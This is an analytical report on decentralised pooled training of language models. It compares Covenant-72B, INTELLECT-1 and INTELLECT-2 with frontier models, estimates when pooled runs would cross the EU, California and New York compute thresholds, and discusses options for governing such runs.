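Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, probably in part because the checkpoint came from so early in its planned training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the model, but this checkpoint came before that stage. Its training text also included code and languages other than English, which MMLU hardly measures. The result shows that a lot of FLOP can produce a weak model, but for these reasons it isn't strong evidence against pooled training.

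Covenant-72B and K2 are the closest to a comparison at equal compute. K2 took about 14 per cent more compute, and the two averages are 0.3 points apart, so pooling did no visible harm. But the models learned from different text. Most of Covenant-72B's came from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web pages published in 2024, after Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues suspect that data and training recipes explain the remaining differences between the models, and they warn that the comparisons are not fully controlled. Better text could also have offset a loss from averaging the peers' updates. Testing this would require training the same model on the same text in a single cluster.

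Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from the last 1.3 per cent of its training text, a richer mixture that included instructions, mathematics and code. This phase raised its MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, while its scores on four of the other six benchmarks fell slightly. Without this phase, Covenant-72B would have been three points behind Llama-2-70B on MMLU.

The chat versions are just as hard to rank. Covenant AI fine-tuned its model outside the pool, and the resulting chat model scored 26.3 on a test of competition mathematics, against 19.1 for K2's chat model, but only 63.9 on school-level word problems, against 79.0 for K2's.

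### How many years behind

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Covenant AI published Covenant-72B in March 2026. By these tests, the best pooled model was about two years and eight months behind a model from a large company.

Covenant-72B was further behind the frontier than it was behind Llama 2, which wasn't a frontier model even when it was new. GPT-4, released four months before Llama 2, used about 24 times as much compute as Llama-2-70B. If the compute used in frontier runs grew fivefold a year up to Grok 4, it passed Covenant-72B's level in early 2021, which makes the delay about five years by compute alone.

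Clark also compares Covenant-72B to Llama 2, and calls it a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. He sees the run mostly as a demonstration that pooled training can produce models that are of some use but far from the frontier. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the large laboratories' success, but the test scores support his view. He can imagine pooled models becoming common on people's own devices while proprietary models run in the cloud. Covenant-72B would be awkward to run on those devices because it takes up 36 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, while a model of INTELLECT-1's size would need only 5 gigabytes.

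INTELLECT-1 compares better with models that took equal compute than with models of the same size. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about 98 on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. That is similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of compute and came out around the same time. Kryś and colleagues found that pooled models do worse than others of the same size. This is consistent with Epoch's estimate, because large companies often train a model of a given size on far more text, which takes more compute. INTELLECT-1 has almost seven times as many parameters as the Qwen model, so it costs more to run.

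### Reinforcement learning in a pool

Generating answers, the bulk of the work in reinforcement learning, needs no exchange of gradients, so it suits pooled machines well. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* run started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained. Each step of the run went roughly as follows:

1. Relay servers sent the latest version of the model to the contributors.
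2. The contributors' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics or programming.
3. Software gave each answer a 1 if it was correct and a 0 if it wasn't, and adjusted the score for how closely the answer kept to a requested length.
4. Validators checked that the contributors had really used the right model.
5. A central cluster trained the model to make the better answers to each problem more likely.

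More than 800 machines contributed, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 20 peers at a time for Covenant-72B. The contributors had little to send back. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the entire pool would send about 160 megabytes of plain text per step, whereas every peer in the INTELLECT-1 run had to send 10 gigabytes per exchange.

Sending out the model was harder, taking 14 minutes on average to deliver 62 gigabytes to everyone. Prime Intellect made the process asynchronous, so contributors kept generating answers during the delay with a version of the model that was two or more steps old. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a version up to four steps old made no visible difference to learning.

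Cheating is also easier to catch than in pretraining, where Nous Research says that finding a practical check is an open problem. Each contributor submits a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. A validator can recompute the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated the text, because it can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token.

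Generation took about four and a half times as much compute as training, partly because the software discarded and replaced problems on which all 16 answers got the same score. The model learns nothing from such problems.

We can use this ratio to estimate the total. Two weeks at about 25 minutes a step is 800 steps. With 4,096 answers per step and 10,000 tokens per answer, training took:

6 × 32 billion × 4,096 × 10,000 × 800 = 6.3e21 FLOP

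Adding four and a half times as much for generation gives about 3.5e22 FLOP, a little over half of INTELLECT-1's total. The answer length is a guess, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. The two weeks also covered more than one experiment, so the final model probably used less compute.

This total doesn't belong on the trend for pooled pretraining. Only the central cluster updated the model's parameters, so the run didn't test whether scattered machines can train a model together over slow links. The total also excludes the compute Alibaba used to train QwQ-32B.

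### Did it work?

Prime Intellect reported small gains for INTELLECT-2 over QwQ-32B. The score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test. The two models were 0.1 points apart on the 2025 AIME, and INTELLECT-2 scored about two points lower on a test of following instructions.

Differences this small mean little on such short tests. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 questions, so one answer moves the score by more than three points, as Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. When they repeated tests on nine smaller models with different random seeds, the scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points.

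INTELLECT-2's training may even have made its starting model, QwQ-32B, worse. Kryś and colleagues say the result seems to be a weaker model, citing benchmarking by Hochlehnert and colleagues in *A Sober Look*. That paper's main results table doesn't include INTELLECT-2, so it is hard to say how large the shortfall was. Kryś and colleagues add that the cause could be pooled training or a wider problem with reinforcement learning.

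The wider problem seems the more likely explanation. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that other developers had trained from a small DeepSeek reasoning model using reinforcement learning, and most were not significantly better than the original. QwQ-32B was also a difficult starting point. Prime Intellect found it less stable to train than another model with the same pretraining, and suspected this was because Alibaba had already put QwQ-32B through reinforcement learning.

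With larger models, slow links would also become a bottleneck again. At the speed Prime Intellect achieved, sending out a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits per parameter would take about five hours, or 12 of INTELLECT-2's steps. That is about three times the four-step delay Prime Intellect tested, so a pool would need compression, faster links or much longer steps.

### Starting from an open model

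The quickest way for a pooled project to get a capable model is to download one. Many developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), and anyone can continue training from them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, was trained with 4e24 FLOP, about eight times the pooled record. A project that started from it would be far ahead of Covenant-72B before doing any training of its own.

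Most of the credit would belong to the original developer, though. QwQ-32B already scored 76.6 on the 2024 AIME before Prime Intellect's contributors did any work. We should judge a pool by how much it improved the model it started with, and for INTELLECT-2 that was around zero.

A pool that relies on open models also depends on companies continuing to release them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that open models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant delay, but that companies keep changing their minds about openness. Alibaba, which made QwQ-32B, has recently shown signs of favouring closed releases. If companies stopped releasing open models, pools would eventually have to do their own pretraining.

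### Better methods at the frontier

Frontier companies keep getting better at turning compute into capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had nearly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for pools, because reinforcement learning is the kind of training that suits them best. But the gap also means that a pool could match a company's pretraining and still end up with a much weaker model.

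Pretraining has improved faster since early 2026. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year. This means the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so these figures leave out any gains from it.

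It isn't clear how much of the faster fall comes from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of research at once and moved to larger runs. If so, part of the improvement came from more compute, and a pooled run of equal size would get that part too. The rest would depend on whether the pool's developers knew what OpenAI had learned.

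Epoch AI considers three ways for developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Inventing better methods is unlikely to favour them, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute. Copying can be quick. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, took a tenth as much compute. Training on outputs may cut the compute needed severalfold, but Epoch AI doubts that all three together can make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

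Pooled projects have a much larger disadvantage than that. The largest frontier runs are about 2,100 times the size of the pooled record, so even a full tenfold saving would leave a gap of about 210 times.

A pooled run with as much compute as a frontier run could use only some of the frontier's methods. It could use anything in the open literature, as Covenant AI did with DCLM and with its final phase of richer text. It would get secret methods late, if at all. OpenAI thought carefully before publishing even its loss figures, because they show competitors where it stands, according to its chief scientist, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Beyond the compute to match the final run, the pool would also need compute for experiments, which take up most of the compute spending at AI laboratories, according to Epoch AI. Some methods may also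 not work over slow links or with heavily compressed updates.

Suppose that a pooled run matched the frontier in FLOP, lost half of its compute to averaging, and used older methods that needed three times as much compute for the same result. It would do about as well as a frontier company's run with a sixth of the compute. With frontier runs growing fivefold a year, it would be about 13 months behind.

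## What the largest plausible pooled run would mean for compute thresholds

Pooled runs can come under laws on advanced AI without matching frontier runs. Several of these laws apply above a fixed amount of training compute, and pooled training has already passed the lowest of these thresholds. Training Covenant-72B took nearly five times 1e23 FLOP, the level above which the European Union normally treats a language model as a general-purpose AI model.

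### The thresholds in force

Legislators want their rules to apply to the developers of the riskiest models, preferably before those models exist. Developers can't test a model before training it, but they can estimate how much compute the training will use. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The Commission still uses it because developers can estimate it easily and it reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single number.

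Compute also gives governments something physical to regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that large training runs need equipment and power that outsiders can detect, that governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and that anyone with the right records can count the FLOP used.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
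| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 1e23 | In force | Copyright policy and public summary of training content, plus technical documentation unless the model is open |
| Proposed international agreement | 1e24 | Not adopted | Ban on larger runs |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 1e25 | In force | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security |
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 | In force | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties for large companies |
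| New York's RAISE Act | 1e26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Transparency reports, with more duties for large companies |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposed the 1e24 ceiling. The 1e23 figure is a guideline, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. The two state laws define a frontier model in the same words, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

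The EU kept its 1e25 threshold in a large revision of the AI Act in July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but the threshold may not last much longer. France and Germany had pushed for a higher number to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission can change the number without a new law and planned to review it in 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April it still hadn't committed to an update (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

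Before its law took effect, New York changed the test for which developers count as large from compute to annual revenue above $500 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. California already used that revenue test. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the state's definitions.

### When pooled runs would cross them

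The time until pooled runs reach a threshold T depends on the current record and the yearly growth factor p:

years = ln(T / 4.8e23) / ln(p)

If the compute of the largest pooled run grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's publication in March 2026, it would pass 1e25 FLOP in about 1 year and 1e26 FLOP in about 1.8 years. At 5-fold a year, it would take about 1.9 and 3.3 years. The table also shows the dates if growth from Covenant-72B's level resumes only in December 2026. The last row uses the growth rate from INTELLECT-1 to now, with Covenant-72B still the record.

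| Growth per year | Starting from | 1e24 | 1e25 | 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | March 2026 | June 2026 | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 5× | March 2026 | August 2026 | January 2028 | July 2029 |
| 20× | December 2026 | March 2027 | December 2027 | September 2028 |
| 5× | December 2026 | May 2027 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| 2.8× | December 2026 | August 2027 | November 2029 | February 2032 |

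The first two rows are already wrong, because no known pooled run reached 1e24 FLOP by August. The later starting point is more realistic.

If pooled and frontier runs both grow fivefold a year, pooled training never catches up, but it passes every threshold in the table by spring 2030. Even if pooled runs grew 20-fold a year while frontier runs kept growing fivefold, they would take five and a half years to close today's gap of about 2,100-fold, but less than two years to reach 1e26.

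The hardware for these runs exists. At 30 per cent utilisation, about 3,900 H100s could perform 1e25 FLOP in 100 days, and 39,000 could perform 1e26. Those chips would provide about 0.02 and 0.2 per cent, respectively, of the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. A volunteer network the size of Folding@home would probably fall short of 1e25, and a million gaming cards would fall short of 1e26. But 1 per cent of the world's AI chips would be enough to pass every threshold.

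Recruiting enough peers looks harder. A 100-day run of 1e25 FLOP would need about 290 peers like those that trained Covenant-72B, a run with about 17 peers contributing at a time. With Covenant AI's method and fast links of 4 gigabits per second, a pool of 300 peers would spend about as long downloading updates as training. So 1e25 FLOP is near the limit of what that method can do with peers of that size. A 1e26 FLOP run of the same length would need about 2,900 such peers, or fewer but much larger ones, and probably a different way of exchanging updates.

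Thresholds count all the FLOP a developer uses, including those wasted by averaging across replicas. By Epoch AI's rule for estimating this loss, a pool of 290 replicas needs about three times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model, so 1e25 FLOP in the pool would produce a model about as good as 3.3e24 FLOP on a single cluster. A pool of 2,900 replicas needs nearly five times as much, so its 1e26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 2e25 on a single cluster, roughly what GPT-4 took. The rule comes from small models and may exaggerate the loss for large ones. Still, a pooled model just above a threshold will probably be weaker than most other models just above it.

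### How unusual such a run would be

Many companies will have crossed 1e25 by the time a pool does. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above that level in April 2025, and two above 1e26. They forecast the world's total AI compute, estimated how much would go into training, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023. They expected 103 to 306 models above 1e25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 1e26, with a median of 81.

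Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts from the size of the largest run and works down. Its central forecast is about 30 models above 1e26 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and over 200 by the start of 2030, which reaches Kumar and Manning's median about a year earlier. Epoch AI expects 61 models by 2030 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. Like Kumar and Manning's forecast, Epoch AI's covers only models that are notable in some way, such as being widely used or highly cited, so the full count is probably higher.

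If pooled compute grew fivefold every year from now on, a pooled training run would pass 1e25 FLOP in October 2028, when about 160 models would already be above that threshold. Regulators would have little reason to single out the run for its size, though it would be unusual in having no large company behind it.

The growing number of models also puts pressure on governments to raise the thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 1e26 FLOP. With that tenfold increase, a pool would cross the threshold about nine months later if pooled compute grew 20-fold a year, or 17 months later if it grew fivefold.

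Governments could also tie the threshold to the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a rule would exempt pooled projects for much longer. The gap between the largest pooled run and the frontier would have to shrink from 2,100-fold to tenfold before the rule covered it. That would take nearly four years at Epoch AI's growth rates, and it would never happen if pooled and frontier runs grew equally fast.

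Whether that exemption is sensible depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from abilities that nobody has yet learned to defend against, a model far behind the frontier adds little. But if a certain level of skill at, say, designing weapons is dangerous even when other models already have it, the rule would stop covering models at that level as the frontier advanced. Better training methods make this worse, because they let developers reach the same level with less compute. Epoch AI reports estimates of this improvement from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so 1e25 FLOP in two years could train a model as capable as one trained with 3e25 to 3e26 FLOP now.

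### Who would answer for a pooled model

Suppose a start-up recruits 300 contributors in twenty countries, trains a language model with 1.2e25 FLOP and publishes the weights.

Under the AI Act, most duties fall on the "provider" of a model. When a collaborative or consortium has different people or organisations develop a model and then releases it, the Commission's guidelines say that the provider is usually the coordinator, though it might be the collaborative itself. The Commission decides case by case. Here the provider would almost certainly be the start-up, not the 300 contributors.

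Moving the company abroad wouldn't exempt it from the Act, which applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, including by uploading it to a public repository for download there. The Act covers only releases that are part of a commercial activity, but the model itself can be free. Volunteers with nothing to sell might argue that their release isn't commercial, but a start-up that pays contributors in its own currency would have a much weaker case.

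The start-up's duties would begin before training:

1. Estimate the training compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above 1e25, notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the number and how the company calculated it.
2. If the estimate is below 1e25, keep track of the actual total and notify the Commission once the run seems likely to exceed the threshold.
3. Test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks.
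4. Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.
5. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The first duty suits a company that sets aside its chips before training, as the Act's preamble describes. The organisers of a pooled run can't be sure how many contributors will join. Covenant AI had to extend training when participation fell, and another project might attract more peers than it planned for and cross the threshold unexpectedly. The total compute is also harder to count. Covenant AI infers each peer's work from its hardware and the time allowed. About 24 peers were typically active, but the software used updates from only 17, so counting the rejected work would raise the total by about 40 per cent.

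The security duty is the hardest to meet. A company can guard its own data centre, but a pool's infrastructure belongs to its contributors, some of them anonymous. With Covenant AI's method, every peer also holds a complete copy of the model. Theft matters less if the company plans to publish the weights anyway, but the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run, well before publication. Splitting the model among machines, as Macrocosmos did for Orion-100B, would leave each contributor with only part of it, which would be much less useful to a thief.

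The start-up would have a good chance of getting out of these duties. A model above 1e25 counts as a systemic risk because the Act presumes that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this standard rises over time. Covenant-72B performed about as well as a model over two years old. If the new model were similarly far behind, the start-up could submit test results to rebut the presumption. It would have to prove its case, though, and the duties would apply until the Commission accepted it.

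Losing would be expensive for a small company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, recall a model from the market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover, whichever is higher. By comparison, the work that Covenant AI accepted from its peers cost about $1.6 million.

#### Open weights and borrowed models

Publishing the weights reduces a provider's duties, but only below the systemic-risk threshold of 1e25 FLOP. The provider of an open model doesn't have to prepare technical documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Above the threshold, the exemptions end unless the Commission accepts that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

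The licence must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A model would not qualify if its licence banned commercial use, or if its contributors kept the weights divided among themselves and the project sold access. Selling access this way may appeal to some pooled projects.

A pool can get its most capable model by modifying someone else's open model, which may also bring far fewer new duties than training from scratch. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, at about 4e24 FLOP, that would be 1.3e24, nearly three times what Covenant-72B took in total. If the pool can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model isn't a systemic risk, the threshold is 3.3e22 FLOP. INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning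 used about that much, by the rough estimate above, but enough is public about its starting model to estimate the original compute, so the one-third threshold would apply instead.

#### The state laws

At 1.2e25 FLOP, the start-up would be well below the thresholds in California and New York. Suppose its next run takes 1.2e26.

California's law covers a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used or intends to use more than 1e26 FLOP. That includes the start-up but not a contributor who supplies a few servers. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, but sending it to contributors for training doesn't, because the definition excludes copies that mainly serve development.

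The start-up would then have to publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. It also couldn't make materially false statements about catastrophic risks.

California reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Those companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The most prominent pooled-training start-ups had together raised far less than $500 million by 2025, so they are unlikely to have revenues that high. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, but only those under common control, so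 the revenue of a rich company that just lent the pool some chips wouldn't count.

New York uses the same threshold: all developers above 1e26 must produce a transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a single contributor there might be enough to bring a pooled run under it. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

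California's legislators spared small developers deliberately. They wrote in the opening section of SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They added that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need more legislation. A large pooled run would be this kind of case.

#### Pools without a coordinator

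All of this depends on finding someone in charge of the run. That is easy for the projects so far, because a named company or team chose the data, wrote the software and announced the result. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training network had become fully decentralised, but that some developers were aiming for it. In a fully decentralised network, the participants' machines would organise the run among themselves, and anyone could join without permission.

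It is hard to say who would have legal duties for a pooled run. Each contributor might supply too little compute to fit California's definition, and the EU would have to decide whether a loose network could be a provider. Whoever started the run would be the obvious candidate in either place, but that person might have no way to change or stop it.

### Does pooling undermine control through compute?

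Kryś and colleagues worry that pooling could make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Even when a company publishes a model's weights, running it for millions of users takes specialised chips, usually in large data centres that a government can order to shut down. A decentralised network would have no central site to shut down, during training or afterwards, and if some machines dropped out, the others would carry on.

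One well-equipped machine can run Covenant-72B. Once a model of that size is public, nobody can shut down every copy, however its developer trained it. Pooling would matter more for a model too large for most machine owners to run alone, if a network could both train it and keep it running.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters that governments can monitor and if models below the threshold are harmless. Pooled training could remove the need for such clusters, and better training methods could make models below the threshold harmful.

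Some developers hope to remove the first condition. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes compute as useful for regulation because it is concentrated, and presents decentralised training as a direct attack on that concentration. If developers can divide training into pieces that suit consumer hardware, networks of small contributors could train capable models. Whether training can be divided this way is still very uncertain. The largest pooled run so far used data-centre chips, and the volunteer projects for ordinary computers are much smaller.

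Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments can watch those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. Kryś and colleagues agree that compute will remain important. The new methods change how developers can connect their chips but don't reduce the number they need, so large companies should stay ahead and export controls on chips should keep working.

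Both sides have a good case, but at different levels of compute. Heim and Pilz are right about the frontier, where a run now takes 100,000 chips or more. Their argument is weaker at 1e25 FLOP, because far more than a dozen organisations could assemble 3,900 H100s. Many of them could do so in one building and wouldn't need to pool. At about $15,000 per H100-equivalent per year, renting that many for 100 days would cost about $16 million. So control at this level is getting harder mainly because chips and training methods are improving. Pooling makes it harder still by adding developers who couldn't pay for a cluster themselves.

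Transformer points out that reinforcement learning could make training over the internet more competitive with frontier runs, because it needs less communication and therefore fewer large sites or special cables. INTELLECT-2 is an early example, although it barely improved on its starting model.

Supporters of pooling value wider access because a few companies that owned all the capable models could gain great economic and political power over everyone else. Cheap, collectively owned models would be an alternative. Kryś and colleagues, who take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, also note that pooling could make use of private data. Car makers, for example, hold recordings that they don't want to hand to an AI company, but they could train on them locally and share only the model updates. Countries could cooperate on a model in the same way without sending their citizens'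 data abroad.

The data argument is stronger for now because it doesn't require a large pool. The argument about power holds only if pooled models are good enough to compete and control is really shared. In the largest run so far, one company chose the data and wrote the rules for scoring contributors, who each needed an expensive server. Releasing the weights for free probably widened access more than the pooling did.

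Kryś and colleagues suggest judging pooled training by how much it adds to existing risk. If pooled models stay well behind the frontier and defences keep improving, governments may not need to intervene. This argument seems right for a model like Covenant-72B, since anyone can already download stronger ones. It would be less convincing if the big developers stopped releasing their weights and pools became the main source of open models.

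### What governments could do

#### Tracking chips

Governments could require owners to register their chips, or limit the size of unmonitored clusters. *The Closing Window* considers lowering that limit if pooled training improves, but acknowledges that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Each peer in the Covenant-72B run needed only one server with eight B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so tracking such peers would mean tracking individual servers. If all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were in servers of that size, owners would have to register about a million servers.

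*The Closing Window* suggests, following Rahman (2026), that a limit on memory might be enough. Governments could also ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for the traffic of hidden training runs, but according to the paper, providers probably couldn't catch a competent adversary.

Chips could in principle count their own FLOP and report the total. Ansari finds no working prototype that is secure enough, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years to get the chips into wide use. Counting from April 2026, they would be in wide use by late 2031 at the earliest, after most of the dates in the table above. Chips already sold would have no such meter, including the older ones that pools may find easiest to obtain.

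#### Checking cloud customers

Cloud providers could check who their large customers are, as banks do. They already keep records of chip-hours, power and network use for billing, and Ansari rates this information as usable now. Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Software can recognise AI training from such records with about 95 per cent accuracy when customers aren't trying to hide it.

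These checks work best when one customer rents the whole cluster. In a 100-day run of 1e25 FLOP, a peer like those that trained Covenant-72B would do about 0.35 per cent of the work, so its cloud provider would see only a small customer. Several providers would have to share information to see the whole run, and they would still miss any servers that contributors own. Prime Intellect's first run would have been easier to check, because contributors rented their machines through the company's platform.

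A 2023 American executive order, revoked in January 2025, defined reportable clusters in a way that missed pooled training entirely. It required reports on clusters that exceeded 1e20 operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. No server in a pool has a link anywhere near that fast, however large the pool becomes.

#### Putting duties on coordinators

The EU's approach of holding the coordinator responsible fits the current projects best. Pools need publicity to attract contributors, so regulators can learn about a run from its announcement. The coordinator also controls the training data, the schedule and the software, which makes it the only participant that could test the model or halt the run.

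The approach does not work for a run that somebody starts and then leaves the network to continue, and it does little about people who want to stay hidden. If the duties apply only to runs with a coordinator, it could also push honest projects towards designs without one. Regulators could reduce that incentive by keeping the duties light for models that are clearly behind the frontier, as the EU's procedure for contesting a classification already allows.

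#### Judging the company or the model

Rules that depend on a developer's revenue are simple to apply and exempt small projects. They suit laws aimed at the largest companies, but they would work poorly for a successful pool because they would treat its model as low-risk even if it became highly capable.

Testing the finished model would be more direct. The Commission can already designate a model trained with less than 1e25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. Judging models this way would cover a pool that started from a strong open model and improved it with little compute, and it would not penalise a pool for wasted FLOP.

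One possible test is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The loss figures OpenAI has published for its models measure the same thing. Anyone can measure the perplexity of a published model without knowing how many machines trained it or who owned them. But perplexity captures little of the gains from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that scattered machines do best.

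Any test of the finished model also comes late for a pooled run, because with Covenant AI's method every contributor already has a copy by the time the test begins. A company that trains a model alone can keep it on its own servers if the model fails the test.
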